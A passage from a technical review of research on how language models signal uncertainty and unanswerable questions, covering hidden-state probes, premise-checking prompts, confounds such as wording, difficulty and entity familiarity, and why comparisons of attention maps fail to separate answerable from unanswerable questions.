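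Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. They weren't trained on CREPE's vocabulary or labels, so this is some of the study's best evidence that different kinds of unanswerable question share a signal, though a modest one.

Two features of the test may have lowered the scores. CREPE's labels are partly a matter of interpretation, which limits how well any method can match them. The models also had to answer in a few words (at most 24 tokens), although the forum's users want explanations, so the confidence scores describe short replies and might differ for full ones. Wagner did not grade the answers for correctness, so CREPE tests only whether a signal detects false premises and can't reproduce the L-shaped pattern.

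### When should a model check the premise?

The weak results from direct questions suggest that telling a model to look for false premises may not help much. Wagner tested this in Llama 8B and Qwen 7B with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions that were not used to train the probe. One prompt only asked for an answer, and the other added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

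With the simple prompt, neither model explicitly challenged any premise. With the added instruction, Llama challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one reply to a sound question, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. The instruction made Llama object much more often but did not make it much better at telling which questions had false premises.

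Wagner then used the hidden-state probe to choose the prompt. The about 35% of questions that the probe rated least answerable got the instruction to check the premise, and the rest got the simple prompt. For comparison, Wagner also gave the instruction to the same share of questions chosen at random.

| Which questions got the instruction | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound questions challenged | Qwen: false premises challenged | Qwen: sound questions challenged |
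|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random selection | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Selected by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the probe, the challenges were more selective but missed more false premises. Llama's precision, as usually defined (the share of challenges aimed at a false premise), rose from 56% to 75%, although Wagner describes the change as roughly tripling precision. Half of the test questions had a false premise, compared with about a quarter in CREPE as a whole. With CREPE's lower share of false premises, if Llama challenged each type of question as often as it did in the test, its precision would be about 50% with the probe and 30% without it.

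A model can also be right to challenge a question but give a wrong correction. When every question got the instruction, Wagner could confirm a correct objection for only 47% of the false-premise questions in Llama and 61% in Qwen. The check used a model that judges whether one text implies another, and it may have missed some correct objections because of their wording.

### One threshold or two?

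If confidence and answerability are separate signals, a model could answer only when both are high enough. Wagner compared this rule with a threshold on confidence alone, a threshold on answerability alone, and a logistic regression that combined the two scores into one. On SelfAware, each rule could let the model answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones it would get wrong. Each rule had to meet both limits with 90% statistical confidence on a separate set of questions.

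For Llama, the two-threshold rule met the limits and kept 75% of the correct answers on the final test, compared with 31% for confidence alone. The combined score kept 81%. Only 16 questions in that test had correct answers, so these percentages represent 12, 5 and 13 answers, and the two methods that use both signals differ by one answer.

In the published results for Qwen 14B, both the two-threshold rule and answerability alone met the limits, although Wagner concludes that only the two-threshold rule did. The two-threshold rule kept 8 of 17 correct answers, and answerability alone kept 6. The outcome also depended on how the questions were divided. In 100 random divisions, the two-threshold rule met the limits 68 times for Llama and 18 times for Gemma.

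Combining signals can help even when the only aim is to avoid wrong answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) added a probe that predicts correctness from hidden states to several measures of entropy, including semantic entropy. Across three datasets, the combination ranked answers better than entropy alone, and its gains were the largest and most consistent of the methods tested.

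### Confidence before the answer

Wagner measured confidence after the model had answered, but used hidden states from before the answer. This difference in timing is separate from the difference between correctness and answerability, as *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) shows. Query-level uncertainty is an estimate, made before the model writes anything, of whether it can answer a question. The paper calls a question "answerable" if the model's own answer turns out to be correct, so in Wagner's terms it is predicting correctness.

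Their prompt asks whether the model can answer the question accurately, with "yes" or "no" as the only options. They apply the output step to hidden states from several layers and tokens, calculate the probability of "yes" relative to "no" for each, and take a weighted average:

$$\text{Internal Confidence} = \sum_{n}\sum_{\ell} w_{n,\ell}\, P(\text{yes} \mid h_{\ell,n}).$$

Here $h_{\ell,n}$ is the hidden state of token $n$ at layer $\ell$, and the weights $w_{n,\ell}$ add up to 1. They fall quickly with distance from the last token and the last layer. For a given token, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the one before that 1%.

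This method needs no training, and its main advantage is speed. With Qwen 14B on school mathematics problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 152 seconds for semantic entropy. Its AUROC there was 0.67. Chen and colleagues describe this as the best in the comparison, but they also report 0.69 for the probability of the whole answer. On trivia, the method reached 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best method that examines answers. A system could use such a score to decide when to search for information or pass a question to a larger model. This would help less with unanswerable questions, because a search may find nothing and a larger model may have no better answer.

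Trained probes can also predict correctness before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted correctness on other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did. This agrees with Wagner's finding that hidden states from the end of the prompt predict correctness in the larger models.

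### Uncertainty and error inside the model

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate traces of uncertainty and error in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. For Llama, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and each layer's set has 32,768 features.

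The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Patel and colleagues called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain". They then compared groups that differed in only one respect:

- Features more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones were uncertainty features (700 in Llama).
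- Features more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones were incorrectness features (255).
- Features that met both conditions were mixed features (102).

To test what the features do, the researchers set them to zero while the model ran. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. Removing an incorrectness feature changed it by an average of 0.03 points. The researchers also removed 55 mixed features together, selected because removing each one reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. This cut the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% on new questions. Removing an equal number of random features, selected in the same way, had almost no effect.

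Removing the mixed features made Llama far more confident but barely more accurate, which is the clearest evidence that confidence can change with little change in correctness. The evidence for separate incorrectness features is weaker. When Patel and colleagues divided the answers at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of the incorrectness features in Llama stayed in the same category, compared with 90.2% of the mixed ones. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the features they identified may be chance findings.

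Three mixed features from one layer predicted whether Llama's answers were correct slightly less well than the entropy of the output did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.805). When Llama had "I don't know" as a fifth option, it answered 91% of the questions, with 63.7% accuracy. A rule based on the three features made better choices about when to abstain, with 66.0% accuracy on the 90% of questions it left answered.

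Every MMLU question has a correct option, so this study provides no evidence about unanswerable questions. It does show that "uncertainty" in the hidden states need not match uncertainty in the output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result while its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

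### Model size and sample size

Wagner's largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. It was also compressed to 4 bits per weight, which may be one reason its confidence predicted even correctness poorly. The study also used few questions. Each model answered 28% to 42% of about 150 answerable questions correctly, giving only about 36 to 63 correct answers, and half of these went into training the classifiers. Gemma's AUROC of 0.82 for predicting correctness from confidence has a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.93.

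Some evidence for larger models comes from their replies. Ren and colleagues asked 18 models either to answer a question or to say whether it was flawed or beyond their ability. They calculated a separate F1 score for each explanation, counting only unanswerable questions and answerable ones that the model failed to answer correctly. A model that always said the question was flawed would score 67% for detecting flawed questions and 0% for recognizing its own limits.

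On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82.5% for recognizing flawed questions and 86.6% for recognizing its own limits, so it could often tell the two apart. Gemini 3 Flash scored lower on questions that require knowledge, at 72.0% and 29.0% respectively. Reasoning training sometimes made models worse at telling the two apart. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 84.8% for recognizing its own limits in mathematics without such training and 0.0% with it, although its accuracy was almost the same.

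These models could be using surface cues too, because the flawed and the difficult questions came from different datasets. Ren and colleagues also examined only what the models wrote. Their results therefore don't test whether the L-shaped pattern holds in models of this size.

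## How far can the hidden-state signal be trusted?

A probe can predict which questions a model will get wrong, or which have no answer, without detecting uncertainty. It may instead detect a question's wording, its difficulty, or how familiar its subject is. All three tend to correlate with uncertainty, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show whether the probe relies on uncertainty or on one of them. Researchers try to separate these explanations by giving the same task to a classifier that has no access to the model, or by choosing cases that rule out one explanation.

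### Wording

This problem predates the probes. Asai and Choi trained a classifier to predict whether a text contained the answer to a question, but showed it only the question. On Natural Questions, it was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for always choosing the more common label. On SQuAD 2.0, its accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 50% for a constant guess and 94.1% for a system that also read the passage.

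Asai and Choi then examined 50 of the Natural Questions examples that the classifier got right. About a third were too vague to answer or not really questions. Some had telltale words, such as "which of the following" with no options after it. Others asked for a list, such as the top ten air defense systems, which a single paragraph rarely provides.

Wording reveals much less if the same question appears twice, once with a passage that answers it and once without. *Knowing When Not to Answer* used such pairs from MuSiQue, and a bag-of-words classifier scored an AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. On mathematics problems that differed by a small edit, it scored 0.24, probably because its training data included near-copies of the test problems with the opposite label. Probes on hidden states beat the classifier by at least 0.44 on every mathematics and passage dataset, so vocabulary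 can't explain their success there. However, a bag of words can't measure how well a passage fits its question, so a probe might still be responding to a passage being slightly off topic.

The question alone can also predict whether a model will answer correctly. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) ran questions through a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts. A classifier on the encoder's output, with no information from Llama 3 8B, predicted that model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. A question's subject and format can help with this prediction, because Llama was better at some subjects than others and a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

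On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.826 and a probe on Llama's hidden states had 0.888. When the training and test questions covered different subjects, the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703. Seo and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as what information about the model itself contributes. The gap grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so the hidden states did add information, but far less than an AUROC of 0.888 suggests.

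They also object to using SelfAware to test self-knowledge, because it labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable regardless of what a model knows about mountains.

A probe can also predict errors from the dates in questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that mix easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training, where a mention of 2025 can signal an error. The paper adds obscure questions about older events that the model also gets wrong, and counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats a classifier that uses prompt features such as year, subject and length.

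### Difficulty

Hard questions produce more errors, so a probe that only estimates difficulty can predict errors well. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates this effect from information about a particular attempt. If $\lambda$ is the share of pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt in which both are at the same question, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{different}}.$$

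Suppose a model makes four attempts at an easy question and gets three right, and makes four at a hard question and gets one right. A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at that question, so $\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{same}}$ is 0.5. There are 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt. In six of them both attempts are at the same question, so $\lambda$ is 6/16 = 0.375. If the score is higher for the easy question, it ranks nine of the other ten pairs correctly. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.75, although it contains no information about how any individual attempt is going. With only one attempt per question, $\lambda$ is 0 and the AUROC can't be used to tell whether a probe has that information.

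Bulut tested this on about 192,000 attempts at mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted whether a given attempt would succeed with an AUROC of 0.873. For a smaller model trained on R1's output, Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that uses hidden states from the first four tokens of an attempt. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when comparing attempts at different problems, but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. A follow-up found some signal in three of the 22 problems suitable for the same-problem comparison. In two of those three, the failed attempts were also much shorter.

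*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a clearer signal within questions. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token; the one Kirin studied has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. The model attempted logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin trained a probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

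Kirin then generated 1,164 more puzzles and compared the probe with a baseline that included six facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states added only 0.053 to the baseline that included difficulty (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). But Kirin also compared correct and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, where difficulty can't explain a difference in score, and the probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

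The visible text can explain the probe's result, however. A word-based classifier given the same 48 tokens picked the correct attempt in 75% of the pairs. In most pairs, the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner than the correct one. In the remaining pairs, the probe did no better than chance. The model may have been moving towards an answer faster in the wrong attempts, in a way already visible in its writing. Results within questions were not clearly better than chance on school mathematics problems or in another version of the model.

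*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found a similar result for written conclusions to logic problems. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the answer itself.

Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't work for answerability, because answerability is the same for every attempt. The nearest equivalent is to compare a matched pair that differs only in whether the needed information is present, like the MuSiQue pairs.

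### Familiarity

Hidden states also reflect whether a model recognizes the person or thing in a question, and this can affect whether it answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question, even about a famous basketball player, and strengthening the "known" one could make it invent an answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction. Steering one way raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known entities, and steering the other way lowered them from 73% to 0% for unknown ones.

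But a model can recognize a subject and still be wrong about it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may use this association to say something true about Obama and Chicago, or to say falsely that he was born there instead of in Honolulu. (The paper's example of a true statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong, because he taught law there.) In contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston might guess a plausible birthplace, such as Portland.

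Cheang and colleagues tested whether hidden states distinguish both kinds of error from correct answers. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they ran the model again with attention to the person's name blocked and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If an answer comes from what the model associates with the name, blocking that attention should change the probabilities a lot.

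Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$. In terms of entropy $H$, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}.$$

For example, suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 100% before blocking, and "Chicago" and "Portland" 50% each afterwards. The average of the two distributions gives "Chicago" 75% and "Portland" 25%, and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The original distributions have entropies of 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. If blocking doesn't change the distribution, the divergence is 0.

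The researchers called an error "associated" if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Earlier research found that models recall a fact in three steps. Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden states of its name, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and later layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn. The steps that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors, but much less for unassociated ones.

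They also calculated what attention carries from the name to the last token at each layer $\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \sum_k \sum_j A^{\ell,j}_k \left(h^{\ell-1}_k W_V^{\ell,j}\right) W_O^{\ell,j}.$$

Here $A^{\ell,j}_k$ is the attention weight that head $j$ gives to token $k$ of the name, $h^{\ell-1}_k$ is that token's hidden state, and the two matrices determine what the head copies from it. In the middle layers, the vector $a^\ell$ was long for both correct answers and associated errors but shorter for unassociated errors, so strong attention to the subject doesn't reliably show that an answer is true.

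The hidden states of the name followed the same pattern. Their length was about the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. At the last token, the hidden states of unassociated errors were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with 0.2 within each of the other two groups. A probe can therefore learn a common pattern for unassociated errors.

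Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting, which selected errors that depended heavily on attention to the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results and point to the other two steps as independent evidence. The researchers could detect one kind of error much more easily than the other. The table shows the AUROC for separating each kind from correct answers in Llama.

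| Information used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention weights from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In the last row, page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as the model's hidden states did, even though page views contain no information about the model. The probes could therefore be detecting mostly how well known a person is. For associated errors, the best probe was still better than guessing, so hidden states may contain some information about truth, but not enough to rely on.

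Training the model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 errors of one kind, paired with refusals, and 1,000 correct answers that it was supposed to keep. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it treated associated errors like correct answers. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for questions that had produced them to only 33%.

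The experiment tests two small base models on four facts about people, and all the questions have answers. It could still explain why probes predict correctness well in mixed datasets such as Wagner's. If most errors involve unfamiliar subjects, a probe can score well just by detecting unfamiliarity. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes "transient" errors, which come from missing knowledge, from "stubborn" ones, which a model repeats with confidence.

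A probe trained on correctness can also follow the model's own opinion. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether their own answers to mathematics and film questions were right, then looked at cases where the model confidently misjudged its answer. In all eight tests across subjects, a direction computed from correct and wrong answers gave higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to correct answers it rejected. Lu selected these cases deliberately, so they don't show how often such a direction would fail in ordinary use.

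### New kinds of question and conversations

A probe that detects unanswerable questions in one dataset may not detect them in another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested this in October 2026 with six models and two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerable question. SUM and UMWP include mathematics problems with missing information, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue include questions whose accompanying passages don't contain the answer, and SelfAware and KUQ include questions that nobody can answer.

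Probes carried over well between datasets of the same kind, with AUROC values of 0.77 to 0.97 for mathematics and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages. Results varied much more when probes were tested on a different kind of dataset. Probes trained on SelfAware were almost perfect on that dataset but scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, which suggests that the two kinds have separate signals. However, after the researchers removed word-related information from the hidden states, the score on SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, reaching as much as 0.80. Scores also depended on the choice of layer, ranging between mathematics and SQuAD from 0.66 to 0.94 with one choice and from 0.38 to 0.94 with another. The paper therefore leaves open whether models have a separate representation for questions that nobody can answer.

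Conversations are harder because a request can become answerable partway through. The researchers built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time, so the request can't be answered until the user has provided all the necessary facts. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she raises ($108).

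Probes trained on single questions failed to tell incomplete requests from complete ones in conversations with the four models tested. In three of the models, the AUROC was only 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and late layers, where such probes normally work best. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank incomplete requests as more answerable than complete ones. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes indicated that the model had enough information before it did, usually one or two turns too early.

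Training new probes on the conversations raised the AUROC to between 0.925 and 0.935, but a bag-of-words classifier that saw only the user's messages reached 0.91. Later turns are more likely to be answerable, so the researchers also compared conversations at the same turn. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and the bag-of-words classifier averaged 0.79. The hidden states contained the information, but a much simpler method could get nearly all of it from the user's messages.

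### What a probe can be used for

These results support using a probe to detect missing information in the kind of task it was trained on, provided that its threshold is set on examples of that task. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested a probe on datasets it was not trained on, making models abstain whenever the probe flagged a question. In two models, it flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions. This still increased correct behavior by 15 to 21 percentage points over the unassisted models, but a one-line prompt about when to abstain beat the probe by 5 to 9 points.

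In conversations, 74% to 88% of the clarifying questions that a probe triggered came at the right time, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random times. But final answers improved in only two of the four models and got worse in one. In the muffin conversation, the probe failed to detect that a fact was still missing, and the model answered $144 before correcting itself on the next turn. Perfect timing would have raised the success rate by at most 8 points, so a more accurate probe would not have helped much.

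A probe can also help decide when to look something up, since it is good at detecting subjects the model knows little about. Discarding the 30% of answers that Kirin's probe rated lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points, but steering the model with probe directions did not improve its answers.

A probe is still unsuitable for certifying that an answer is true. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, 52% of Llama's answers about the most popular people were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A detector that caught every unassociated error but no associated ones would leave 66 of every 100 answers, of which 14 (21%) would be wrong.

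## Why can comparing self-attention fail to separate answerable from unanswerable questions?

Attention weights show which earlier words a model draws on, but comparing them can fail to show whether a passage answers a question. Several features of the attention mechanism can prevent the pattern one might expect, in which the question's tokens attend strongly to the sentence containing the answer and spread their attention when there is no such sentence. No published study appears to have compared a modern language model's attention maps on matched answerable and unanswerable questions, so this explanation rests on how attention works and on indirect evidence.

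### From hidden states to attention weights

An attention head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, describe the values as a memory that the model recalls from earlier tokens. To process token $t$, the head compares that token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to and including $t$. The attention weight on token $i$ is

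$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product scores how well the two vectors match, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix:

$$o_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} v_i\Big) W_O.$$

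The weights for a whole text form an attention map, with one row for each token. A model has a separate map for every head in every layer.

### Two kinds of comparison

"Self-attention similarity" usually means how alike two attention maps are. A common measure is the cosine between maps $A$ and $B$:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{t,i} a_{ti} b_{ti}}{\sqrt{\sum_{t,i} a_{ti}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t,i} b_{ti}^2}}.$$

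The similarity score between two attention maps lies between 0 and 1 because attention weights are never negative. If attention maps could separate answerable from unanswerable questions, two answerable questions should have more similar maps than an answerable and an unanswerable one.

The phrase can also mean how strongly a question attends to a passage. Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, measure this strength as

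$$s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ti},$$

where $Q$ is the set of question tokens and $P$ the set of passage tokens. This is the average share of attention that a question token gives to the passage. For example, if a question has two tokens that give the passage 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention, the strength is 0.2. One might expect a lower value when the passage lacks the answer.

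### The closest direct test

In *EQuANt (Enhanced Question Answer Network)*, Aubet, Danks and Zhu (2019) studied a reading-comprehension network with fewer than a million parameters. One of its layers scores how well each word of a passage matches each word of a question. They examined these scores for answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable questions written for the same kind of passage, and questions from unrelated articles.

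In their examples, self-attention peaked sharply both for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones written for the passage. The word "when" in an unanswerable question still matched the part of the passage about dates. Attention was more diffuse only for questions from unrelated articles.

Aubet and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict answerability from these attention weights. It gave every question a 0.69 probability of being answerable, the share of answerable questions in the training data, and was right 49.9% of the time. A classifier that used the network's encoded text after the attention layer was right 70.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the first classifier failed because of the similar peaks. However, another classifier that used the encoded text also gave every question 0.69, and the successful one trained for nearly twice as many steps. The classifiers'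 design and training may explain part of the difference.

*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) gives an example that concerns meaning rather than answerability. RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, had to judge whether "The president was advised by the doctor" and "The president advised the doctor" each implied that the doctor advised the president. Only the first does, yet the attention maps in all 24 layers barely changed between the two. The researchers inspected this one pair by eye. RoBERTa also judged that both sentences had the implication, so its maps may have looked alike because the model missed the difference.

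### Rows that cannot differ

Prompts often put the passage before the question. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the question doesn't affect how the model processes the passage. If two prompts share a passage but end in different questions, the attention rows for the passage are identical in every head and layer.

With a 300-token passage and 12-token questions, 300 of the 312 rows are therefore the same. If a researcher calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of corresponding rows and averages the results, the average will be about 0.96 (300/312) even if the question rows all score 0. If they score 0.5, it will be about 0.98.

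Comparing only the question rows avoids this problem, but those rows could differ for reasons unrelated to answerability, because the questions use different words. The fifth token might be "treaty" in one question and "signed" in the other. Pairing the same question with two different passages keeps the question's words constant, but the question must then come after the passage. If it comes first, its rows are identical in both prompts, because its tokens can't attend to the passage that follows.

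### Relative scores only

Softmax keeps the differences between scores but discards their overall level. Suppose a question token's scores for four passage tokens are (2, 1, 1, 1). The resulting weights are about (0.48, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17). Scores of (−3, −4, −4, −4) give exactly the same weights, although every score is 5 lower. Adding any constant $c$ to all the scores has no effect, because it cancels:

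$$\frac{e^{s_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}} = \frac{e^c e^{s_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A token with a weight of 0.48 therefore matched better than the others, but it may still have matched poorly. A passage that lacks the answer still has a best match, and that match can receive as much attention as a real answer would.

Looking at the scores before the softmax may not solve this problem. Adding a constant to all of a token's scores doesn't change the head's output, so training doesn't reward making that constant meaningful.

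### Attention sinks

In many heads, most tokens give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how much attention the last token gave to the first in 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The average was often more than half of the total, except in the two lowest layers.

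*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, attributes sinks to the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention must go somewhere, and the first token is always available. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful to the model.

The geometry of the vectors explains how the first token attracts so much attention. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them:

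$$q_t \cdot k_1 = \lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_1\rVert\cos\theta.$$

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys, which alone would lower its attention score, but its angle to the queries is small enough to compensate. The key therefore acts like a constant added to the first token's score, largely independent of the later token's query.

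A sink can hide a large change in the rest of a row. Suppose a question token gives 0.80 of its attention to the sink, 0.12 to the key word in a passage, and 0.01 to each of eight other words. For an unanswerable question, the weights might be 0.80, 0.04 and eight of 0.02. The weight on the key word has fallen by two-thirds, but the cosine between the rows is

$$\frac{0.80^2 + 0.12 \times 0.04 + 8 \times 0.01 \times 0.02}{0.809 \times 0.803} \approx 0.99.$$

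Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 gives the rows (0.60, eight of 0.05) and (0.20, eight of 0.10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.75. The strength of attention to the passage is 0.20 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the change.

High cosines occur even between different models. *IAM* (2025) compared attention maps across models and found an average cosine of 0.954 for models of different sizes in the same series, and 0.568 for models from different series. Models in one series have similar designs and training data, so their attention may really be alike. But if two different models can reach 0.954, a similar value for two questions in one model is weak evidence that the model treats the questions alike.

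### Averages over many heads

Attention sinks are much stronger in some heads than in others. In Llama 3 8B, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) reports that many heads, but not all, have queries that stay similar from token to token, which is a condition for stable attention patterns. Averaging over all heads can therefore hide the few that respond to a particular question.

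Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and one of them puts 0.60 of its attention on the key sentence when the sentence contains the answer and 0.10 when it doesn't. If the other 31 heads put 0.05 on it either way, the layer's average falls only from 0.067 to 0.052. If no head in any other layer changes, averaging over 32 such layers shrinks the difference to about 0.0005.

Luo and colleagues found that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, certain heads in the middle layers consistently gave more attention to the sentences that supported an answer. They used attention to choose which retrieved documents to keep, then had Llama 3.1 8B answer from those. Without further training of the attention heads, accuracy was 40.9% when the selection used heads just after layer 15, compared with 12.4% after layer 7 and about 26% after layers 23 and 31.

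Looking at each head separately solves the averaging problem, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them. Some will separate a small set of answerable and unanswerable questions by chance, so any promising head needs to be tested on new questions.

### What the weights leave out

An attention weight shows how much of a token's value vector a head collects, but not what that vector contains. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage contains the director's birth year, 1969, and another contains only the year the film won an award, 2019. A head that attends to years might give "1969" and "2019" the same weight, although only "1969" answers the question.

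The length of a value vector matters too. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. For example, if one token has a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.12 and a value vector of length 2, their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.24 before multiplication by the output matrix. A comparison of attention maps would mostly reflect the larger weight, even though that token contributes less to the head's output.

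Heads also differ in how much they contribute to their layer. Katz and Belinkov used GPT-2's output step to turn each head's result into a ranking of the vocabulary. They then counted how many of the head's top 50 tokens were also in the top 50 for the whole attention step. Only the few heads with the longest output vectors shared many tokens with it. A comparison that weights all heads equally does not account for this difference.

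The main experiment in the same study used 100 statements that GPT-2 completed correctly, such as the one beginning "The capital of Norway is". Katz and Belinkov repeated it with random statements from the same dataset, of which GPT-2 completes only about 8% correctly. The overlap between the heads and the attention step was almost the same, so they concluded that attention works the same way in both cases.

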